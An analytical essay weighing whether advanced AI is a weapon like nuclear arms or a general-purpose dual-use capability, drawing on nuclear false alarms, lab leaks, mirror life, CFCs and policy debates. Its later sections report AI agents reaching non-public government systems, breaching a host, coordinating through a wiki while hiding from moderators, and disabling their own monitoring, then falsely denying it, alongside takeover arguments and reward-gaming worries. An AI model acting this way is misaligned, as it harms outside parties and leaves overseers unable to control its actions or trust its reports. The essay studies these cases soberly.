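Barrett and colleagues ran their model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. In one version, leaders might believe a false alarm at any time, and in the other only during a crisis between the United States and Russia. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) instead surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Their question covered every nuclear-armed state but concerned a single inadvertent detonation rather than a whole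 war.

| Estimate | Event | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, launch possible at any time | Mistaken US or Russian launch, per year | 0.9% (mean 2%) | 0.02% to 7% |
| Barrett and colleagues, launch possible only in a crisis | The same | 0.3% (mean 1%) | 0.001% to 5% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | Inadvertent detonation anywhere by 2030 | 1.3% | 0.1% to 10% |
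| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | The same | 0.1% | 0.01% to 0.5% |

The first two ranges contain 90 per cent of the model's results, and the other two contain the middle half of the answers. Over about six years, the experts' figure averages roughly 0.2 per cent a year, and the superforecasters' averages less than 0.02 per cent.

The model's figures may be too high because of how it treats steps that have never happened. No president is known to have launched on a false alarm, so Barrett and colleagues start by treating every probability as equally likely, then adjust for the absence of launches. With this method, even after ten false alarms without a launch, the average chance that the next one leads to a launch would be 1 in 12. The top of the range, 7 per cent a year, also fits poorly with history, because it implies only about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 40 years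 without a mistaken launch. On the other hand, Barrett and colleagues note that their model omits many ways the system could fail.

The comparisons within the model are probably more reliable than its totals. The median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders more time to check a warning. Odom had felt this lack of time a month before the NORAD alarm, when he took a call at four in the morning about a missile launch off Oregon. The report was false, but it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). That autumn he argued against plans to launch missiles rapidly on electronic warning because the warning systems were "just not good enough" (National Security Archive,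 2019).

### Did the safeguards work?

Brown told Carter that the 1979 false alarm had severely tested the system, but that the system had corrected its errors before they could spread and people had been able to override the computers. He admitted that a future malfunction might cause another false alert.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was much more pessimistic about technology of this kind. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee and are so tightly connected that one failure causes others before anyone can step in. According to *High reliability organizations* (2019), Perrow blamed the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station on the system, not its operators. Other researchers studied organisations that run dangerous equipment with very few accidents, such as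 aircraft carriers, and credited training, backup systems and a culture of reporting mistakes. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) doubt that those findings apply well to complex, high-risk systems.

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory to nuclear weapons. In *Limits of safety*, he argues that extra safety devices often create hidden ways for several parts to fail together, and that organisations learn poorly from near-accidents because their members protect their own interests. He also thinks the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have ended worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if relations had been tenser.

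The 1979 alarm gives some support to both sides. Backups are useful when they can't all fail for the same reason. Three headquarters saw the same false attack because their screens shared a source, but the satellites and radars did not depend on the faulty display and exposed the error within a minute. Similarly, in Petrov's case, the other satellites repeated the mistake but no radar did.

Analysts disagree about whether any of these incidents came close to war. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* concludes that the world has been lucky, and that individuals have several times prevented disaster by disobeying protocol. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, contrast this view with that of the French analyst Bruno Tertrais, who thinks none of the incidents came very close. Tertrais seems right that several more things would have had to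 go wrong each time for war to start. But the remaining safeguards were mostly human judgement under time pressure, and nobody has tested how well that would hold up during a war. AI could also change what people base that judgement on. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, warns that keeping a human in charge may mean little if that person relies on an AI system's assessment and has no time to check it.

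False alarms are not a clear exception to the rule that catastrophe requires misuse, because a president who launches after one still orders the launch. The laboratory accidents are clearer exceptions, because nobody involved had to decide to hurt anyone.

### Escapes from laboratories

In 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus spread through China and the Soviet Union and then around the world. H1N1 had stopped circulating in people twenty years earlier, and the new virus was almost identical to strains from about 1950. Flu viruses mutate constantly as they spread, so this one had almost certainly been kept frozen in the meantime. Most of those who fell ill were under about 26, because older people still had some immunity. A common but very rough estimate is that 700,000 people died.

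How the virus got out is still uncertain, though few people now think it was an attack. It could have escaped from a laboratory, but World Health Organization scientists thought this unlikely at the time because laboratories in the region said they had not been working with such strains. The virologist Peter Palese later reported that a leading Chinese colleague had told him it came from vaccine trials on several thousand military recruits. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall, who reviewed the evidence in the journal *mBio* in 2015, also considered a vaccine trial the most likely source. If that is right, researchers exposed people to the virus on purpose, but did so to protect them from flu.

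In April 1979, staff making anthrax weapons at a Soviet plant in Sverdlovsk accidentally released spores over the city. According to Ken Alibek, workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift started production without replacing it. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat for more than a decade. In 1994, Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in *Science* that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip of the city downwind of the plant, and that animals had died as far as 50 kilometres away. They estimated that the plant might have released less than a gram of spores.

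SARS, a respiratory disease, killed 774 people in the epidemic of 2002–03. After health workers had stopped the epidemic, the virus infected laboratory workers on three separate occasions:

- In September 2003, a student in Singapore caught it from a sample of another virus that SARS had contaminated.
- In December 2003, a scientist in Taiwan caught it while cleaning up a spill.
- In the spring of 2004, two researchers in Beijing fell ill at an institute that had used a supposedly inactivated virus. The outbreak reached nine people, and the mother of one researcher died.

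The first two patients recovered and infected nobody else. Health workers in Beijing stopped the third outbreak by isolating patients and quarantining hundreds of their contacts. They might have failed to stop a disease that, unlike SARS, often spreads before people feel ill.

The arithmetic for deliberate attackers also applies to accidents. Suppose 50 laboratories work with a virus capable of causing a pandemic. If each has a 1 in 500 chance per year of letting it infect someone outside, and 1 in 20 of these infections starts a pandemic, the yearly risk is about 0.5 per cent. These figures are also invented, but the risk in this example does not depend on anyone's motives, so screening staff for malicious intent would not reduce it.

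### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, mirror images like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Some biologists hoped eventually to build a whole mirror bacterium.

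In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of the natural ones, unless strong evidence emerged that it was safe. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and often have to cut up proteins with enzymes that would not fit the mirror versions. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and plants with little resistance. The viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. If it could find enough food, it might spread through the environment permanently. Adamala had been trying to build a mirror cell and gave up the work.

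Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the group thought doing so would take at least a decade. How well one would grow is also uncertain, since many natural nutrients would have the wrong handedness for it. Still, a single failure of containment might be irreversible. Someone would have to decide to create the organism, but their aim could be to make better medicines. Mirror life could come close to what Bostrom calls a Type 0 vulnerability, in which careful people set off a danger by accident, although in this case scientists spotted the danger early.

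The response has been fairly quick. In February 2025, many attendees at a meeting marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA signed a statement against creating mirror life. Conferences in Paris and Manchester followed that year, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Researchers still disagree about how early the work should stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins, would make mirror drugs much easier to produce, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. In January 2026 the scientists who set the Doomsday Clock listed mirror life among the world's main biological threats and complained that governments had no international plan for it.

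### Refrigerants and the ozone layer

Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a family if they leaked. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found a safer replacement, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are neither flammable nor very toxic. Manufacturers later also used CFCs in spray cans, foam and air conditioners.

CFCs are so stable that they can drift up to the stratosphere, where the ozone layer blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. There, strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone. In the simplest version of the cycle:

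Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted the damage in 1974. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring.

No single refrigerator did measurable harm. Suppose a refrigerator is worth 100 to its owner and does 200 worth of damage, spread evenly over five billion people. The owner bears almost none of that damage, so buying the refrigerator makes sense, but if everyone buys one, everyone ends up worse off. Bostrom classifies such problems as Type 2b. Better motives wouldn't have helped before 1974, because nobody knew about the damage. After that, manufacturers had a weaker excuse, and some spent years disputing the science.

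Governments responded with the Montreal Protocol of 1987. It first required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998, and later amendments required a complete phase-out. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, gave developing countries more time, and from 1990 included a fund to help them pay for substitutes. Every country eventually joined. The treaty's scientific panel reported in 2022 that ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA calculated in 2009 that, without controls, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

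That harm would have been on the scale of a catastrophe, though spread over a very long time, and it would have come from people keeping their food cold. The treaty had advantages that other agreements may lack, because a few companies made most of the CFCs and could profit from selling the substitutes.

### When competition makes everyone less safe

In a 2019 *Lawfare* article, *Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure*, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argue that people usually sort the dangers of a technology into accidents and misuse. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, such as a faulty machine or a malicious user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add a third, structural risk, in which a technology changes people's incentives and surroundings so that harm becomes more likely even if nobody is careless or malicious. In one of their examples, technology that makes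 an enemy's nuclear forces easier to find could put the enemy's leaders under pressure to use them early in a crisis.

The nuclear arms race had already produced a similar problem. In 1970 the United States began deploying missiles that each carried several warheads aimed at different targets, partly to get past any Soviet missile defences. The Soviet Union followed within about five years. If each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and it takes two warheads to destroy a silo, an attacker with one warhead per missile would use its whole force to destroy half of the enemy's. With ten warheads per missile, it could destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and have 800 left. Each side would then have a reason to strike first in a crisis and to fear that the other would.

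Neither government wanted this. Each had a sensible reason to add warheads, whatever the other did, and replacing either leader with a more peaceful one might not have changed much. Submarines reduced the danger because they could still retaliate after an attack. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser when deployment began, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully. The United States has since gone back to one warhead on each of its land-based missiles.

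Structural risk differs from misuse. A nuclear war would still need someone to order the first strike, but the arms race helps determine how likely that is. Competition can also lead to accidents that nobody intends, as when a laboratory hurries its safety checks to publish before a rival. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today’s AI Threat* makes a related argument that AI's dangers resemble the uncertain, cascading effects of a nuclear winter more than the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack. It mentions disinformation that spreads distrust and algorithms that increase polarization.

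### Which dangers belong to which technology?

False alarms are mainly a danger with weapons, especially those that people can fire within minutes. A mistaken warning at a gene-editing laboratory would not trigger a missile launch. Harm from ordinary use is mainly a danger with general capabilities, because small effects add up only across many users, and people buy useful things in enormous numbers. The constructive value that is supposed to make these capabilities safer therefore creates this danger.

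Escapes can happen with both weapons and dual-use technologies, but only if what escapes can spread or reproduce. Williams and colleagues found that news of an accidental nuclear explosion would leave the median forecast of a nuclear catastrophe unchanged, since one explosion need not lead to another. A contagious virus can start a pandemic from one infected person, whether it came from a weapons plant or a vaccine laboratory. Competition also affects both weapons and dual-use technologies, but it is more dangerous where striking first brings an advantage.

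A general capability can therefore cause catastrophe without deliberate misuse. CFCs are the best evidence, because scientists understand the chemistry well and can estimate what would have happened without the treaty. The evidence from biology is less complete. No known laboratory accident has killed millions, and the 1977 flu, which may have come nearest, might not have started in a laboratory.

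## Does advanced AI fit either class?

In early 2026 the American military wanted to use Anthropic's AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of people in the United States and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that Anthropic said no American company had received before. Commentators on the dispute soon argued about what kind of technology AI is. A government that saw AI as a new nuclear weapon would be unlikely to let a private company set conditions on its use, but few people would want a government to treat the makers of electric motors that way.

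### The case that AI is a general capability

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, March 2026), Dwarkesh Patel rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb "does one thing", he says, whereas AI is closer to industrialization, which transformed the whole economy. Industrialization also produced aerial bombing, chemical weapons and eventually the atomic bomb. Governments in free societies responded by restricting particular weapons and uses, without claiming the right to requisition any factory they wanted. Patel would regulate AI the same way, by banning destructive acts such as cyberattacks.

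Patel still thinks AI could do harm, for example through mass surveillance. He estimates that the United States has 100 million security cameras. If an AI model examined one frame from each camera every ten seconds, it would process about 3.2 million frames per camera per year. At 1,000 tokens a frame (tokens are the small units of data that models process) and 10 cents per million tokens, watching the whole country would cost about $30 billion a year. Patel expects the price to fall tenfold every year, so by 2030 this surveillance could cost less than remodelling the White House. He thinks AI inherently favours this kind of control because it amplifies whatever power people already have, and governments start with the most.

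Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn also argue against the comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Nuclear technology has civilian uses, but it supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, and its most important geopolitical use is in weapons. AI has uses in almost every industry, and even armed forces will probably use it mostly for work other than attacking targets. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips, most of which come from one Taiwanese company, but smugglers move them across borders and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Even the crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI, like engines or aircraft, becomes more valuable gradually as its quality improves.

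Horowitz and Kahn allow one exception, for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It might give whoever built it first a lasting advantage, in which case it would matter in the same all-or-nothing way as nuclear weapons. They consider this idea ambiguous and unproven.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and expect it to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories had electric motors for nearly 40 years before productivity rose much, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and working methods. They also think that whether a capability is harmful depends on its context. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether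 it will be used for marketing or fraud, so they would put most defences elsewhere, such as in email filters.

They do accept one nuclear comparison, with power stations. Countries raced to build warheads but not reactors, partly because a reactor accident mainly harms the country that built it. They expect accidents with civilian AI to follow the same pattern. However, their analysis leaves out military AI, where the comparison with weapons is most plausible. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they also note that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, which they do slowly. Slow economic change is therefore little protection against misuse, and the risk depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

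| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Destruction and deterrence | Work in most of the economy, including military work |
| Scarce ingredient | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Advanced chips, but efficient methods need fewer |
| Making another | Needs more of the scarce material | Anyone who has the model's files can copy them |
| Value to its owner | Very high even for a crude weapon | Rises with quality |

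### The case for the nuclear comparison

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have to take charge of developing superintelligence. In a passage that Patel quotes, Aschenbrenner finds it insane that a start-up might develop it alone: "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise."

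Ben Thompson applied similar reasoning to the Pentagon dispute in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. He argues that international law ultimately depends on power, and that some capabilities limit what even the United States can do, which is why it can bomb Iran but not North Korea. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in January that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". If AI is that powerful, Thompson argues, a company that builds it and decides how others may use it is creating a rival to the American military, which no government would tolerate. He thinks the company must either accept subordination or expect the government to destroy it or remove its leader.

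Thompson's conclusion is conditional, and he says that current models are obviously not yet so powerful. He also predicts how a state would behave without showing that it would be right. He thinks elected leaders should make these decisions, but describes his main argument as "more basic and brutal". Noah Smith discusses Thompson's argument in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* and likewise sees the dispute as a struggle over who holds ultimate power in society.

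Patel agrees that no government would let the only company able to build nuclear weapons veto their use. But the Pentagon could have bought AI from about half a dozen of Anthropic's competitors, and he expects the market to stay competitive. He also doubts that handing superintelligence to the government would be an improvement. If one organisation gained an insurmountable lead and could take over the world, he would agree that it should not be a private company.

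Patel and Thompson therefore disagree more about how concentrated AI will be than about what it is for. Thompson could accept that AI has thousands of peaceful uses. Electricity does too, but a government would still be alarmed if one company could switch off the whole country's supply. Thompson also argues in the same essay that the best defence against AI will be more AI, and that openly available models are ultimately safer, which few people would say of warheads. He compares AI with nuclear weapons only by the power they might give their owners, and that comparison is compatible with AI being a general-purpose technology.

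### Learning from a poor match

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history and found that many of the lessons do not depend on the two technologies being alike. For example, Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. He concluded that even very tight security would not keep rival AI developers far behind, so a company could not safely delay its safety research until just before it built a very powerful system.

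Researchers have also adapted concepts from nuclear history. Most of the scholars Hatz reviewed think that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is not a specific weapon. One group instead combined an arms race model with a model of companies racing for a patent. In the combined model, investment in safety can increase overall danger, because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. The danger is also especially high when competitors are closely matched.

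Hatz adds that we can learn from a nuclear policy even if it failed or doesn't suit AI. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and rivals could well say the same of a plan that locked in one country's lead in AI. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but Hatz chose works that drew on that history, so we can't tell from the review whether aviation or biotechnology would have taught us more.

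In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) thinks that comparing AI to nuclear weapons is steering AI policy off course, although she finds the comparison helpful in one respect. Politicians and the public worry about giving one person too much responsibility, whether that person is an American president who can order a nuclear launch alone or the head of a leading AI company whose decision can eventually affect millions of people. But nothing done with nuclear weapons resembles releasing a powerful general capability to the public. A nuclear launch could kill enormous numbers of people within half an hour of the president's order, whereas a company that releases a model causes harm later and indirectly, when people use it maliciously.

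Gibbons also notes that the comparison has become common in government. In 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in 2025 the energy secretary called the race to develop AI "Manhattan Project 2". The phrase is misleading if it suggests a race with a clear end. The first atomic test showed that the bomb worked, but AI may have no comparable moment if Horowitz and Kahn are right that its value grows gradually.

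### Why deeper understanding is dual-use

In *ASI existential risk* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), the physicist Nielsen (2025) argues that AI's generality is a reason to worry, because "deep understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use". People want AI that can discover how the world works because such knowledge brings enormous benefits, but harmful discoveries often lie close to helpful ones. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, and it also helped lead to nuclear weapons. Nobody could have learned the physics behind the benefits without also learning the physics behind the bomb.

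Nielsen thinks that training AI to withhold dangerous knowledge is an unstable safeguard. Finding the truth is a fairly clear goal, but people disagree about which truths are too dangerous to reveal, and armed forces or open-source developers may draw the line differently from a company selling to consumers. People can also remove the safeguards from models whose files are public. An attacker may therefore find a model that will help, even if every careful company's model refuses.

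Nielsen argues that alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, may reduce the chance that people lose control of AI while bringing dangerous capabilities closer. Human feedback, an alignment technique, made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the most quickly adopted consumer products ever, which helped start a race to build more powerful systems. Nielsen sees the fundamental issue as how much power AI provides, whether people or machines use it.

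In a postscript, Nielsen considers an objection. Someone in 5000 BCE who imagined a world in which each person had a thousand times as much destructive power would probably have expected ruin. Instead, people developed the rule of law and better government. Nielsen accepts that this helped a great deal, but fears that our understanding of nature is now growing much faster than our ability to govern how that understanding is used.

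A second objection is that understanding alone rarely gives anyone the power to destroy, because a bomb also needs uranium and a biological attack needs laboratory skill. Nielsen expects superintelligence to lower these barriers, since it could also run experiments and operate equipment. Even if it does not, his argument applies well to fields such as code-breaking, where an attacker mostly needs knowledge.

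Much of the encryption that protects banking and private messages relies on calculations that are easy in one direction and hard in the other. Anyone can multiply 61 by 53 to get 3,233, but finding the two primes that produced 3,233 takes longer. When the number is hundreds of digits long, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find its primes in a useful time. Nobody has proved that a shortcut is impossible, so anyone who gets better at the relevant mathematics, for whatever reason, might find one.

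In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that they had found weaknesses in cryptography. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. It also said that the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research, according to a New York Times report that Digg summarised in December.

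The same abilities can also make people safer. In October, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that one of its models had worked out the source of some unexplained numbers in a widely used American encryption standard. Some people had suspected that the National Security Agency chose the numbers to create a secret way in. The numbers came from an ordinary random number generator, which makes that suspicion much less plausible. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, recommends disclosing weaknesses carefully but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies.

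The cryptography findings fit the original argument quite well. The research has great constructive value, and someone would still have to choose to exploit a weakness before it harmed anyone. The findings also support Nielsen, because a model that is good at mathematics in general is likely to be good at the mathematics of breaking codes.

### Is AI a tool or an agent?

So far, AI has looked like an exceptionally broad dual-use technology. But AI agents also choose and take their own steps towards a goal, often without anyone approving each one. If an agent chose a harmful step by itself, there might be no human who misused it.

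Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most extreme version of this case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers build a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it scores well in training, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line, and they don't fully understand the result. Training on long, difficult tasks favours systems that keep trying and find ways around obstacles. Such a system may end up pursuing something other than what its trainers wanted, much as evolution favoured people who had children but produced people who like sweet food and invented contraception. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a system much more capable than people would take what it needed, and that everyone would die as a side effect.

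Some steps in this argument have much more support than others. Hardly anyone disputes the description of training, and researchers have often seen AI systems pursue something other than what their designers wanted. The claim that a superintelligence would defeat every human attempt to stop it concerns systems that don't exist yet, so nobody can test it directly.

Some leading researchers take the danger very seriously. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who pioneered the use of human feedback in AI training, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards models for scoring well instead of being helpful, and that models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and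 that we do not know how to control it. Both statements are informed judgements rather than measurements of the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that the risk might really be zero and research could show whether it is. They think it is similar to the risk from an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further observation settled the matter. The risk of nuclear war is different, since more research would not make the future behaviour of governments much more certain.

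Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anybody would give an unreliable system enough power to cause a catastrophe. If a robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paper clips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system would have to behave well in many minor jobs before anyone trusted it with an important one. Some systems might behave well only during testing, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a system's internal workings. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't a reason to reject the argument, which is better tested against the behaviour of AI agents in 2026.

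### What AI agents did in 2026

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In one case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, a model researching the cost of public healthcare reached parts of a government statistics service that the government says were not public, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). The published accounts don't suggest that anyone had asked it to break in.

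OpenAI says the model saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident a hack and said the model had also written files to an internal server. Investigators were still looking into that in late September. Neither side has found evidence that the model reached patients' records. Albanese said the access happened on 18 June, but OpenAI did not tell the responsible agency until 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access, which it said happened during internal training and evaluation, and for its response.

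In another case, OpenAI's agents used a German-language wiki about programming as a message board. They made more than 15,000 edits from mid-May onwards, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a link to a backup page for the others, according to outside researchers' analysis of the site reported by Fortune (2026). The researchers also found attempts to hide the activity from people trying to limit it. The activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site that the researchers linked to OpenAI, whose staff had probably noticed and shut the agents down. OpenAI later said it had not disclosed the incident because it was similar to others it had already shared.

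A more serious incident affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The company reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had attacked it in a way unlike anything it had handled before. OpenAI then acknowledged its part in the breach. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said its own AI had been essential to detecting and investigating the attack.

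Other companies' models have this problem too. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* lists 19 unauthorized actions that agents reportedly took on the live internet during cybersecurity tests that the UK's AI Security Institute began in late July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of these, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to avoid detection or conceal what it had done. Such collections show that the behaviour happens, but not how often, because nobody has counted the tasks that agents completed without trouble.

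### Was there a misuser after all?

The harm was apparently small, which is a good reason not to treat the incidents as near-catastrophes. The Medicare breach seems to have exposed no private records. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes the messages that OpenAI's agents left on ten other websites as closer to spam than hacking. But the small harm is weaker evidence about what the same behaviour would lead to in a more capable agent, or in one that people had connected to something more dangerous than a statistics portal.

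The incidents could also be cases of misunderstood instructions. An interviewee in Scientific American compared AI to the genie in "Aladdin", who grants three wishes, "but you better specify them exactly". This may explain the Medicare breach, since a model that has to find healthcare costs might treat a closed part of the website as one more place to look. It is a less convincing explanation for the messages on other websites, because ITPro reported that the agents were acting against the evaluation's instructions. In October OpenAI described two further cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

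Even if every incident was a misunderstanding, that would not show that serious harm requires misuse, because someone who gives a poorly worded instruction has not chosen to hurt anyone. The cause still matters for finding a solution, since clearer instructions would help with a misunderstanding but might do nothing about a system pursuing a different goal.

A third reply is that people still decide to build, connect and run these systems. They do, which makes them responsible and gives them many chances to prevent harm. But misuse means a deliberate choice to cause serious harm, and OpenAI's staff were trying to train and test a product. If any earlier human decision counted as misuse, the claim would be true of every technology, including the refrigerators that damaged the ozone layer, and we would learn nothing about AI from it.

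Human responsibility may be clearer when an AI agent does harm that nobody asked for. Under Hart and Honoré's rule, a user who freely commits a crime with a tool can break the causal link between the tool's maker and the harm. An AI agent is not a responsible adult, so in these cases no such free choice breaks the link between the harm and the people who trained or deployed the agent.

The incidents give mixed evidence about Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that unreliable systems will fail before anyone trusts them with much. The Medicare breach happened during training and evaluation, when Narayanan and Kapoor would expect faults to appear. But the model could already reach a foreign government's website, so the test affected outsiders. The 84-day delay also shows that a developer can be slow to tell the people who need to respond.

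Scale could make such failures worse. If agents carry out 100 million tasks a day, and one in ten million ends with an agent entering a computer system without permission, there would be about ten intrusions a day. With unrelated causes, these would probably come one at a time, and people could learn from them. But copies of a model share the same flaws, so a million copies might all react badly to the same unusual situation on the same day. A million people with access to a dangerous tool would be less likely to misuse it all at once, because their motives differ.

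Two of the original argument's three premises still hold when AI acts on its own. The claim about nuclear weapons is unaffected, and such AI still has great constructive value, much of which comes from doing a job without constant supervision. The third premise, that a general capability causes catastrophe only if a human chooses to misuse it, can't be taken for granted with AI agents. They have already caused minor harm that no human seems to have intended. None has caused a catastrophe, which would probably require much greater abilities, access to something very dangerous, and the failure of many controls. Whether all of these could happen together is an open question, and AI's usefulness doesn't help to answer it.

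AI's uses place it among the general capabilities, but an AI agent differs from both a warhead and a gene-editing kit because it can choose how to pursue a goal. A virus can also spread without anyone's orders, but it changes only through mutation and selection. The agents on the German wiki, by contrast, responded to the moderators by pointing one another to a backup page.

This ability to choose could also prevent misuse. Patel mentions the East German border guards who refused to shoot in 1989, and thinks AI systems may need their own robust sense of right and wrong so that a despot cannot rely on an army of obedient machines. If a system always obeyed, whoever gave the orders would decide whether it caused a catastrophe. A system that could refuse might stop a would-be mass murderer, but it could also refuse a legitimate order, and people would have to trust its judgement. Patel admits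 that "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment", and would let companies train models with different values so that users could choose between them. That might work for ordinary users, but it would give little protection against a government that chose the most obedient model.

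## Which controls suit a weapon, and which suit a general capability?

A missile silo is easy to identify in a satellite photograph because hardly anything else looks like one. A photograph of a vaccine plant doesn't show whether the tanks inside hold a vaccine or a weapon, and inspectors who went in to check might learn the company's trade secrets. In *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 article in *International Organization*, Vaynman and Volpe argue that such problems help explain why governments can agree to limit some weapons and not others. Almost every technology is dual-use to some degree, so they look at two ways dual-use technologies differ.

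*Distinguishability* is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how far military and civilian development overlap, how people deploy the technology, and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. A battleship is easy to distinguish because it has armour and large guns that no merchant ship needs. When the two uses look alike, governments need better intelligence or intrusive inspections to detect cheating.

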